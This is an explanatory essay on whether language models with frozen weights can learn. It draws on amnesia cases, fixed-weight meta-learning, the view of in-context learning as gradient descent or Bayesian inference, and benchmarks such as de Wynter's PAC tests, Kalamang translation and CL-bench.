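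H.M. had not lost all persistent memory, since he kept the mirror-drawing skill for a year, so his case can't show that general intelligence is possible without any lasting learning. No one has tested a person who had lost every kind of learning, and H.M.'s brain may have gone on adjusting in ways that his everyday thinking needed. But his skill at mirror drawing probably didn't help him with arithmetic. He did need to keep each question in mind while he worked on it. This supports, at most, the claim that a general intelligence must be able to use new information for a few minutes, not that it must retain the information for days.

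The children developed normal intelligence with very little memory for events, so a detailed record of one's own past does not seem necessary for developing it. Lasting factual learning may well be necessary, because without it they could not have learned to talk or read. But childhood is closer to a model's training than to its deployment. Like the children, a language model acquires many facts during training without remembering the occasions on which it learned them. The children's cases therefore don't show whether a system that already has an adult's knowledge must keep adding to it.

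### H.M. and the frozen model

H.M. got better at mirror drawing between the first day and the third, without remembering any of the practice, so something in his brain must have changed and stayed changed. This contradicts *Schrodinger's Memory* (2024), a paper on memory in language models, which treats the hippocampus as a switch that controls whether the brain's long-term weights can change. If that were right, H.M.'s operation would have left him with fixed weights, like a deployed model. He had lost the fast way people store facts and events but still had slower ways to learn, whereas a frozen model has no way to change its weights.

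| | H.M. | Frozen model without notes | Frozen model with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge from before | Largely kept | Kept | Kept |
| Earlier parts of a conversation | Lost once his attention moved on | Kept while they fit in the context | Kept while they fit in the context, and longer if written down |
| New facts, the next day | Almost all lost | Lost | Kept if written down and read back |
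| Skill gained by practice, the next day | Kept | Lost | Kept as far as text or a program can carry it |

Within a session, the model remembers far better than H.M. did. If H.M. had been doing the database agent's job and discovered that electronics prices were in cents, he would have forgotten this as soon as someone asked him about guitars. The model can still read it in its context many questions later. The next day, however, H.M. could have the advantage on a task that relied on a practised skill. He would be quicker than the day before, though unable to explain why, while a model with an empty context would start from the same point as the day before.

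The model may also keep its old knowledge better than people with amnesia do. H.M. could name common objects as well as healthy people could, but on more sensitive tests, other amnesic patients listed only about half as many features of familiar things, such as a shirt. Duff and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may help maintain people's knowledge throughout their lives. Fixed weights need no such maintenance, although the facts they hold can go out of date.

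Notes make up for missing memory better in a language model than in a person with amnesia. *TransformerFAM* (2024), which proposes a form of working memory for language models, likens them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has amnesia and tattoos important facts on his body. Someone with amnesia as severe as H.M.'s has to remember that the notes exist, find the right one, and use it before something else takes his attention, whereas a harness can load all the notes into a model's context at the start of every session. People with developmental amnesia get comparable help from other people, and *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that they depend heavily on family and teachers.

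For facts, notes can make up for most of what H.M. lost. The eight words he failed to learn in 20 trials would fit on an index card with their definitions, and a model that read the card each morning could use them all day. It would not know the words as a person who had learned them does, because it would need the card, but it would give the right answers.

Notes are less suited to the kind of learning that H.M. could still do. In Milner's account, people build up skills such as swimming or pronouncing a foreign language gradually, without being able to describe what they are learning. H.M. could have written himself a reminder to move his hand the opposite way from the one that looked right, but anyone who reads that advice before a first attempt will still go wrong at the points of the star. A model that improves at something over hundreds of attempts on Monday may have the same difficulty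 writing notes, because it can record only what it can put into words or code. It could save the attempts themselves and reread them on Tuesday, but this would restore the skill only if a network with fixed weights can learn a skill from examples in its input.

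## Networks that learn while their weights stay fixed

Researchers have known since 1990 that a network can learn from its input without changing its weights. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate the learning algorithms that other networks use to adjust theirs. A recurrent network feeds some of its own signals back into itself, so activity at one step can influence the next. The theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time.

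### Turning a weight into a signal

Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, explain the conversion for a single connection. In an ordinary network, the connection has a weight $w$ and turns an incoming signal $x$ into $wx$. After each example, a learning rule computes a new weight from the input, the output $y$, the error $\delta$ and the old weight:

$$w_{\text{new}} = f(x, y, \delta, w_{\text{old}}).$$

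A small recurrent network can approximate the function $f$. It has to be recurrent because it needs the old value of $w$, which it keeps as a signal circulating in a loop. A unit that multiplies $x$ by the value in the loop replaces the original connection, so the output is still $wx$. Learning changes only the signal in the loop, which holds what the network has learned so far. The fixed weights encode the learning rule.

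This conversion would be inefficient because it replaces every adjustable connection with a small network. Younger and colleagues found a more efficient method. They treated any recurrent network as a potential learner, though a very inefficient one while its weights are random, and used ordinary training to improve it. The training has to cover many different tasks so that the weights encode a way of learning rather than the answer to one task. Researchers call this meta-learning.

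One of their networks had to learn logical functions of two inputs, such as AND and OR, of which there are sixteen. At each step, the network received two new inputs and the correct answer for the previous step, and the function changed every 256 steps. After training, the error jumped at each change, but the network needed only about ten steps to learn the new function.

The researchers then looked inside the network and found that it represented the sixteen functions as a four-digit binary code. It had learned to identify which of these familiar functions it was given, an ability called task recognition.

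A second network's tasks were quadratic functions with six coefficients, each anywhere between −1 and 1, so it could not rely on a list. It learned a new function from about 30 examples, and its memory held continuous values. One of its signals shrank roughly in proportion to the number of examples seen. The researchers believe this sped up learning by giving early errors more influence. Both networks were LSTMs, a recurrent design with gates that control what enters memory. No other design the researchers tried fully succeeded.

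### Learning from rewards

In these experiments, and in a 2001 companion paper led by Sepp Hochreiter, the network received the correct answer after every attempt. In 2016, two groups extended the method to problems where an agent sees only the reward for the action it took, such as choosing which of two levers to pull.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a harder version of the lever game, in which each lever pays 1 with its own hidden probability and otherwise pays nothing. At each step, a recurrent network receives its last action and the reward, and its internal activity carries over from pull to pull. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many games to increase the total reward per game. Nobody has to program the network to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that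 the goal of increasing total reward implicitly requires the network to explore quickly, because what it finds out early raises its later rewards.

The researchers compared the trained network with the Gittins index, a hand-designed strategy that is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. These are some of the average totals over 1,000 games:

| Game | Random pulls | Gittins index | RL² |
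|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell clearly behind the Gittins strategy only in the longest game with the most levers. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate that strategy, and it did as well as the strategy itself. A network of that size could therefore carry out the better strategy with fixed weights, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it.

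Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, ran a similar experiment with two levers and a network of only 48 memory units. After 20,000 training games, they froze its weights and tested it on 300 new games. The network did better than two well-known hand-designed algorithms, but not as well as the Gittins index. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance, so its success depended on what happened during the game.

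Duan and colleagues also had a network search for a target in small mazes, using only images from inside the maze. It had two attempts at each maze. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt and 39.1 on the second, so it was using information from the first. Occasionally it failed to retain the target's location and searched again.

In all these experiments, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the network's activity is a running summary of the history $c$, so this kind of learning belongs to the context route.

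### Learning functions from a prompt

Most language models today are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the context. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer could learn a new function from examples in its input. They trained one from scratch on numbers alone.

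Each task was a linear function with 20 hidden coefficients. An input $x$ was a list of 20 random numbers, and the output was

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \ldots + w_{20}x_{20}.$$

Each prompt contained inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input whose output the transformer had to predict. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. Training took 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each. Every prompt used a function with new random coefficients, so the transformer saw 32 million different functions. The researchers then fixed its weights and tested it on new functions.

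They compared it with least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, which is optimal for this problem. Without noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so the error of least squares falls to 0 after 20 examples. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

The transformer could not have done this by remembering functions from training. Garg and colleagues calculated that picking the closest of the 32 million functions it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2. They also trained a transformer on only 10,000 different functions. Picking the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5, but this transformer did almost as well as the original.

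The researchers also tested whether the network was just copying the answers of similar examples. They fixed the sign of each of the 20 numbers across all the examples, then asked about an input with a different pattern of signs. After 40 examples, the error was still only 0.004, so the network was not just copying.

Other transformers learned more complicated functions. One was trained to predict the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. Given 100 examples from a new network, it predicted that network's output with an error of 0.17. A network of the same kind as the new network, trained on the same 100 examples in the usual way, by changing its weights, also had an error of 0.17.

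### Gradient descent in an attention layer

These results don't show how a transformer learns while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can do the same calculation as a step of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

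Suppose a model predicts $\hat{y} = wx$ and has two examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. The right weight is 2, so the answer for $x = 3$ should be 6. Half the sum of the squared errors is

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\left[(w \cdot 1 - 2)^2 + (w \cdot 2 - 4)^2\right],$$

and its gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = (w - 2)\cdot 1 + (2w - 4)\cdot 2 = 5w - 10.$$

The weight starts at $w = 0$, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient is −10, so the first step moves the weight to $0 - 0.1 \times (-10) = 1.0$, and the prediction for $x = 3$ is 3.0. The gradient is now −5, so the second step moves the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. Each further step halves the remaining error.

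An attention layer can reach the same 3.0 without computing a weight. For each example it produces a key and a value, and for the new input it produces a query. It multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds up the results. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the layer's fixed weights make the key the example's input, the value its output (apart from a minus sign that is removed at the end) and the query the new input. They also scale the sum by the step size. For $x = 3$ this gives

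$$0.1 \times \left[2 \times (1 \times 3) + 4 \times (2 \times 3)\right] = 0.1 \times 30 = 3.0.$$

The two methods agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. With step size $\eta$ and a starting weight of 0,

$$\Big(\eta \sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\, x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

Gradient descent adds up the examples to get the weight of 1.0, then multiplies that weight by 3. Attention multiplies each example's input by 3 first and then adds up the results, so the weight of 1.0 never appears in the attention layer.

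A second layer can take the second step. The first layer also subtracts its own predictions from the outputs of the two examples, which turns $(1, 2)$ into $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$ into $(2, 2)$. The second layer does the same sum on what remains:

$$0.1 \times \left[1 \times (1 \times 3) + 2 \times (2 \times 3)\right] = 1.5.$$

Adding this to the first 3.0 gives 4.5, as before. Gradient descent changes the weight, while the attention layers keep their weights fixed and change their copy of the examples instead.

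To test whether training would produce a layer that works this way, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on random linear functions with ten inputs. Its predictions nearly matched those of one step of gradient descent with the best step size, and its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling. On inputs larger than those in training, its error grew in the same way as that of gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this type can't do better than one step of gradient descent.

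These layers used linear attention, which omits softmax, a normalising operation that standard transformers apply to the matches. A single layer with softmax did worse than gradient descent, though a second set of keys and values in the same layer can roughly correct for the difference. Deeper stacks of linear layers did better than plain gradient descent, and their behaviour matched a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step.

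### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A different account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which starts with a set of possibilities and shifts belief towards those that fit the evidence. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave "Polish" as the most likely next word. To predict the next word during training, a model has to infer the kind of document it is processing, and biographies often give a nationality after a name. The examples in the prompt are evidence that the same pattern applies.

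Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a concept. The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows, weighted by how probable each is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

They prove that, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the right concept is among those that generated the training data. It therefore explains how a prompt could select a known task, but not how a model could learn a task outside the range of its training.

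The line-fitting example shows why the range matters. Suppose a network was trained only on slopes of −1 and 1 and treats these as the only possibilities. After the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, it will strongly favour 1, which fits badly but much better than −1, so its prediction for $x = 3$ will be almost exactly 3. More examples won't help, because no average of −1 and 1 is greater than 1.

A second network might treat every slope as possible, with slopes near zero more likely. Its best prediction would come from ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls estimates slightly towards zero to allow for noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, the estimated slope is $10/(5 + 0.25) \approx 1.90$ and the prediction is about 5.7. More examples would bring the prediction closer to 6. Both networks would be doing Bayesian inference, but only the second could learn a slope missing from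 its training.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of these a trained transformer resembles. The tasks were linear functions with eight coefficients and some noise, and each prompt had up to 16 examples. The researchers varied the number of different functions in the training data but kept the total number of prompts the same, then tested the transformers on new functions.

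When trained on up to about 64 functions, the transformer predicted as if no other functions existed, doing as well as possible on those and badly on new ones. With more training functions, it began to do much better on new ones than a learner restricted to the training functions could, and its predictions approached those of ridge regression.

The researchers also varied the number of prompts per function and found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ training functions (about 16,000 and 33,000). Below this threshold, more prompts per function pushed the transformer towards treating its training functions as the only possibilities, while above it, more prompts pushed the transformer towards ridge regression, which works for any linear function.

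This is hard to explain as Bayesian inference over the training tasks alone. The list of training tasks was finite even above the threshold, and a transformer that had perfectly minimised its training error would have based its predictions only on the tasks in that list. The trained transformers' ability to learn new functions depended on falling short of that optimum. Larger transformers needed a greater variety of training tasks to cross the threshold, perhaps because they could memorise a longer list.

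The transformer could answer correctly only by working out eight numbers that were not in its weights. The new functions were still linear, so a sceptic could say that it only recognised a linear problem and filled in those numbers. Much of what people learn at work is similar, and so is the database agent's discovery that electronics prices are in cents.

### Do large language models work this way?

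Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these small networks differ from real language models in important ways. Researchers trained the small networks explicitly to learn from examples, whereas language models pick up this ability by training on ordinary text. The hand-built weights in the theoretical work also have properties that real models' weights lack.

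Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently, and how they compared varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples. The researchers concluded that the equivalence between the two methods "remains an open hypothesis".

Shen and colleagues object to one explanation of how large models learn from context, but they don't deny that the models do so. A large model could learn from its context by some other method. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise expected their own work to explain only a limited part of a complex process. But Shen and colleagues do show that we can't assume a large model has an ability just because a small network trained for it does.

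Later work hasn't settled on one explanation. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain self-attention is suited to in-context learning in general tasks and proposes a modified version. *Context Collapse* (2026) presents both the gradient-descent and hidden-task accounts and calls both valuable, but builds on the first.

The small networks matter here mainly as a counterexample to the claim that a system with fixed weights can't learn, whether by definition or as a matter of mathematics. Anyone who thinks frozen language models can't learn enough for general intelligence has to point to a more specific limit.

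### Limits on what a fixed network can learn

One such limit is the length of the context. A linear function with 20 unknown coefficients takes at least 20 examples to determine, and one with 20,000 would take at least 20,000. If each example took 500 tokens, a context of a million tokens would hold only 2,000 examples. A recurrent network doesn't have to keep every example, but it has to fit what it has learned into the activity of a fixed number of units, such as the 48 memory units in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

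Like the database agent's discoveries, this learning disappears with the context. The attention layer in the worked example doesn't store the slope, but it could calculate it again if given the same two examples. In the same way, a model can regain Monday's skill on Tuesday by rereading Monday's attempts, if they fit in the context.

A network can also do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. If each layer performs one step of gradient descent, as in the worked example, it takes seven layers to bring the prediction within 0.05 of the right answer. Trained stacks are more efficient, but they still have a fixed number of layers. A language model can get more steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but this uses up some of the context.

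Training still limits what a network with fixed weights can learn. Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.0006 after 40 examples with inputs of the size used in training. When they made the inputs three times as large, the error rose to 0.58, although the functions were still linear and least squares would have solved them exactly. The transformer had learned a method that worked well for inputs like those in training, but not the general rule.

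The maze network had a similar weakness. Its training allowed two attempts per maze, and when the researchers gave it five, its routes got no shorter after the second attempt, averaging 39.1 steps on the second and 43.9 on the fifth. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, its second route was at least as short as its first in 71% of cases, compared with 92% in the small ones.

A large language model is trained on far more kinds of task than the models in these experiments were, so it may be able to learn a much wider range of new ones. But nobody can count its training tasks as Raventós and colleagues counted theirs, so researchers have to test the model to find out whether it has learned something new from a prompt.

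## Whether examples and documents in a prompt teach the model anything

A language model often answers better if its prompt contains a few worked examples of the task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in GPT-3 without changing its weights. In one task, GPT-3 had to recover a word with random punctuation marks or spaces inserted between its letters. It got 8% of the words right with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with more. On words spelled backwards, it scored below 1% in all three conditions.

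Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from scratch when prompted or recognising tasks it had seen during training, and the question is still open for newer models. If prompts only ever triggered recognition, a model with frozen weights could never learn a rule that was missing from its training.

### Four reviews and a fifth

Suppose a prompt contains four product reviews, each with a label:

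- "A delight from start to finish": positive
- "It broke on the second day": negative
- "I have already ordered another": positive
- "A waste of money": negative

The model then has to label a fifth review, "I would happily buy it again".

A model that only recognises the task would notice that these are reviews with sentiment labels, then judge the fifth review as it learned to in training. A model that only learns from the examples would work out which label goes with which kind of review. Both would answer "positive", so ordinary examples can't distinguish them. Changing the labels can:

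| Labels on the four examples | Recognition alone | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| True | "positive" | "positive" |
| Random | "positive" | A guess |
| Flipped (good reviews are "negative") | "positive" | "negative" |
| Arbitrary (good reviews are "foo", bad ones "bar") | A guess between "foo" and "bar" | "foo" |

A real model may do some of both, which makes the results harder to interpret. For example, a model might start with odds of 10,000 to 1 that the labels have their usual meanings rather than swapped ones. Each example then shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the meaning it fits. Four flipped examples shift the odds by $9^4 = 6{,}561$, so the usual meaning is still ahead by about 1.5 to 1 and the model answers "positive". A fifth makes the swapped meaning almost six times as likely as the usual one, and the answer changes to "negative".

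If two of the four labels are right and two are wrong, the shifts cancel out and the model gives "positive" the same probability as it did at the start. It therefore behaves as if it had ignored the labels, even though it used all four.

### Random, flipped and arbitrary labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the true labels on the examples in a prompt with random ones. They tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. The random labels lowered performance by at most about five percentage points.

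The models benefited more from seeing which labels were available, what sort of text to expect and how to lay out an answer. Even with random English words as labels, they did much better than with no labels. This looks like recognition, because the examples helped without showing a correct rule.

But random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn. When there are only two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, and the wrong ones don't point consistently to any other rule. As in the calculation above, such labels wouldn't favor a new rule over the usual one, even for a model able to learn a new rule.

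In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models examples with flipped labels. They tested several families of models, including Google's PaLM in sizes from 8 billion to 540 billion weights. The small models largely kept to the labels' usual meanings, while the large ones tended to follow the flipped examples. Measured against the true labels, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 90% to 22.5%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was usually giving the answer that the flipped examples called for.

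Jane Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), using 16 classification datasets and three families of models. They measured recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. Even small models scored well above chance at recognition, but larger models and more examples did little to improve it. Learning was weak in small models, but in large ones it improved steadily with more examples and could overtake recognition.

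So the insensitivity to labels in the first study was not a fixed property of language models. All three studies used models that date from 2022 or earlier or are small by current standards. The trend with size suggests that later models would rely more on the examples.

These experiments require very little learning, though. A model that follows flipped labels has learned one bit of information, that the two words are swapped. It still relies on training to tell a good review from a bad one. The same is true when the labels are "foo" and "bar".

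Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, question whether success with arbitrary labels is evidence of learning. They trained a small model on mathematical functions and then tested it on kinds of function not covered in training. It did poorly, and its predictions tended to match whichever familiar function fit the examples best. It could handle unfamiliar labels only when nothing else about the data had changed. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in a theoretical analysis titled *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, likewise conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, though they assume that training consisted of a mixture of such tasks.

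### Strings, mazes and word salad

A better test would use tasks where knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help a model much. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) first asked whether in-context learning could count as learning under a formal definition, then built nine such tasks.

The definition comes from PAC learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In de Wynter's version, a learner $f$ sees labelled examples and then faces a set $E$ of new cases. It has learned the task if

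$$\Pr[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

Here $\text{error}(f,E)$ is the share of new cases that $f$ gets wrong, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable share, and $\delta$ is the largest acceptable chance that the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are below one half.

The definition doesn't specify where the learner must store what it learns. In ordinary machine learning, $f$ is a network after training has changed its weights. In in-context learning, $f$ is the frozen model together with the examples in its prompt, so changing the examples changes $f$. In-context learning therefore fits the form of the definition, but experiments are needed to show whether it meets the inequality.

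De Wynter also requires the inequality to hold whatever distribution the new cases come from. In the usual version of PAC learning, they come from the same distribution as the examples. Under this stricter condition, someone who learned to solve small mazes but failed on large ones would not have learned to solve mazes.

Most of the nine tasks required a yes-or-no answer. In one, the model had to decide whether a binary string contained an even number of zeros. In others, it had to find the pattern "abcabb" in a longer string, check whether one sequence of nonsense symbols was the reverse of another, or decide whether a series of moves led out of a maze. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions from each model.

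To guard against memorised answers, 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the true rule could score at most 95%.

To measure the effect of wording, de Wynter replaced the instructions in some prompts with random words but left the examples intact. This "word salad" removes any description that a model could recognise. For five of the nine tasks, de Wynter also trained three conventional methods on 2,000 examples and reported the best of them. These are the peak accuracies on those five tasks, in per cent, with the language models' scores averaged:

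| Task | Language models, best prompt | Language models, word salad | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Find "abcabb" | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Check a reversed sequence | 61 | 51 | 72 |
| Check a series of stack operations | 73 | 56 | 72 |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81 | 78 | 84 |

(A stack is a list to which a program can add or remove items only at one end. Mixtral is missing from some of the averages because it ran out of tokens.)

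With enough examples, nonsense instructions worked about as well as real ones on the first, second and last tasks. In those cases, the models must have learned the rule from the examples, because the nonsense instructions didn't contain it. The best average scores mostly came with 50 or 100 examples. When the models had to fill gaps in a path through a maze without any instructions, their accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100, partly because they learned to answer in a readable format.

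The models did much worse on reversed sequences, scoring 51% with word salad, about what guessing would give. This casts doubt on any general ability to learn from examples, as does their uneven performance on similar tasks. A finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, can both find "abcabb" and check a route out of a maze. Yet the models averaged 94% on the first task and 63% on the second.

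De Wynter then changed the examples themselves. Shuffling the same examples made little difference, but drawing a new random set for every question lowered accuracy. GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had a negative label, although its results varied more. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that the model learns a rule by comparing positive and negative cases, and it is similar to the earlier result with random labels.

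The new cases came in five sets, each less like the examples than the last. In the search for "abcabb", for instance, the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. Accuracy fell across these sets for every standard type of prompt. It fell most steeply for chain of thought, in which the model is instructed to write out its steps before answering. The fitted slope was −1.4 for chain of thought and −0.4 for examples without instructions. These slopes were much smaller than those for the gains from adding examples, which ranged from 3.3 to 8.3. But chain of thought had also produced the best results on several tasks, so the prompts that made the most use of the examples could also be the ones whose accuracy depended most on new cases resembling them.

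De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one". In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, de Wynter describes it slightly more favorably, as "an effective learning paradigm, but limited".

The lack of robustness is a weakness, but it isn't specific to models with frozen weights. The conventional methods also did worse as the new cases moved away from the examples, on all of their five tasks except counting zeros. They were trained on twenty times as many examples as the longest prompt contained, and one of them was a small neural network that learned by changing its weights. If failing on unfamiliar distributions means that a system hasn't learned, then these methods hadn't learned most of their tasks either.

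A language model with random weights scored zero on all the tasks de Wynter gave it. A trained version gave sensible but not always accurate answers. The ability to learn from examples has to come from training, as it did with the small networks that learned functions from their inputs.

Newer models have since replaced the four tested. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and conjectured that they would do better but still struggle with complex tasks and changes in distribution. The tasks also had little in common with most work, which depends more on documents in ordinary language than on strings of symbols.

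### Kalamang from a grammar book

Few documents contain information that a model certainly didn't see in training. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. It tests whether a model can translate new sentences using a linguist's grammar of more than 500 pages, a word list and about 400 sentences with English translations.

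They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how much its character sequences overlapped with those of a reference translation. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 2, scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

Claude 2 had room for only part of the book. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 could read the whole book along with the word list and sentences. Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. This became a popular example of a frozen model learning a language by reading a textbook.

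Seth Aycock and colleagues tested that description in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). A grammar book contains both explanations and many example sentences with translations. When they separated the two, they found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. They got similar results for Nepali and Guarani. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks directly about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

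The models still learned something from their context, since Kalamang vocabulary was almost certainly missing from their weights and had to come from the prompt. But Aycock and colleagues undermined the idea that the models had understood the explanations and applied them to new sentences, as a student of grammar might. A model could do fairly well by finding similar sentences and reusing their parts.

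They also trained a small conventional translation model on the sentences, changing its weights. On this task, it did about as well as a large language model with the grammar book in its context, although the large model had much more prior knowledge to draw on.

### Newly written laws, manuals and data

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in February, is a larger test of learning from documents. It has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. Most of the researchers were at the Chinese company Tencent or at Fudan University. "CL" stands for "context learning", and the test is separate from Continual Learning Bench (Asawa and colleagues), the source of the database example. CL-bench tests whether a model can apply information supplied by experts, while Continual Learning Bench measures whether an agent gains from its own experience over a sequence of tasks.

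The experts made the information new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as a fictional country's legal system and its precedents. They altered existing material, for example by changing a scientific definition. They also used obscure or very recent documents, such as manuals for new products. On average, each set of documents and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare.

To check that the tasks depended on the documents, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks without the documents, and it solved 0.9% of them. With the documents, it solved 23.7% of the full set, the best result among ten models. Recognition can't easily explain this difference, because the model solved almost nothing from the task descriptions alone. The documents gave it information that it needed and did not have.

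Yet it failed more than three-quarters of the tasks, and the average for the ten models was 17.2%. Dou and colleagues call current context learning "remarkably poor". The scores are hard to interpret, however, because an answer had to meet every one of an average of 16.6 requirements. If a model had an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 requirements, it would solve only

$$0.92^{17} \approx 24\%$$

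of the tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, but a score of 24% is compatible with a model that gets most of each answer right.

Some of the requirements also had little to do with learning. GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field from only a table of the electron's positions. It failed the task because it did not explain an assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position variables. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a formatting error.

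Other failures were more serious. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro was given the manual for an invented fleet of delivery drones and asked to skip the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. The model correctly refused, but its alternative plan left out the airspace request that the manual required and didn't specify which drone should fly or where. It had learned enough from the manual to spot a false command but not enough to write a correct procedure. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures and misapplied it in 62%, and many failures involved both.

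Performance also depended on how the models had to use the documents. All ten models solved more than 29% of tasks that involved applying written regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. They did much worse on legal advice, which required weighing evidence and identifying the parties as well as finding the relevant rule. They averaged 11.8% in the hardest category, which required inferring laws from data or working within a simulated environment.

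This seems to be the reverse of the Kalamang result, where examples helped and explanations hardly did, but the tasks are different. Learning from examples is much easier when the answer to a new question resembles an answer in the examples. A translator can often reuse parts of example sentences, whereas someone with a table of an electron's positions has to find an equation that fits them all.

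Tasks with longer documents were also harder. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of documents but only 5–10% of those with more than 32,000. Limits on input length can't explain these failures, because even the longest set had just 65,000 tokens and some current models accept a million.

There is no human score for comparison. Dou and colleagues point out that the experts who wrote the documents could not be tested fairly, and that people without a background in the field might not be able to follow the material. A low score therefore shows that the models did not meet the experts' requirements, but not that people would learn more from the same documents.

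Later work has tried to raise the scores without changing any weights. *From Context to Skills* (2026) adds a step that turns the documents into written skills for the model to use when it answers. In its tests, this raised GPT-5.1 from 21.1% to 25.8% and the older GPT-4.1 from 11.1% to 16.5%. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve existing methods gave only limited gains over putting all the documents in the prompt.

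Models have done no better with everyday material. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses records such as long group chats and fragments of people's daily activity. The best of ten models solved 19.3% of its 405 tasks, and the ten averaged 13.8%.

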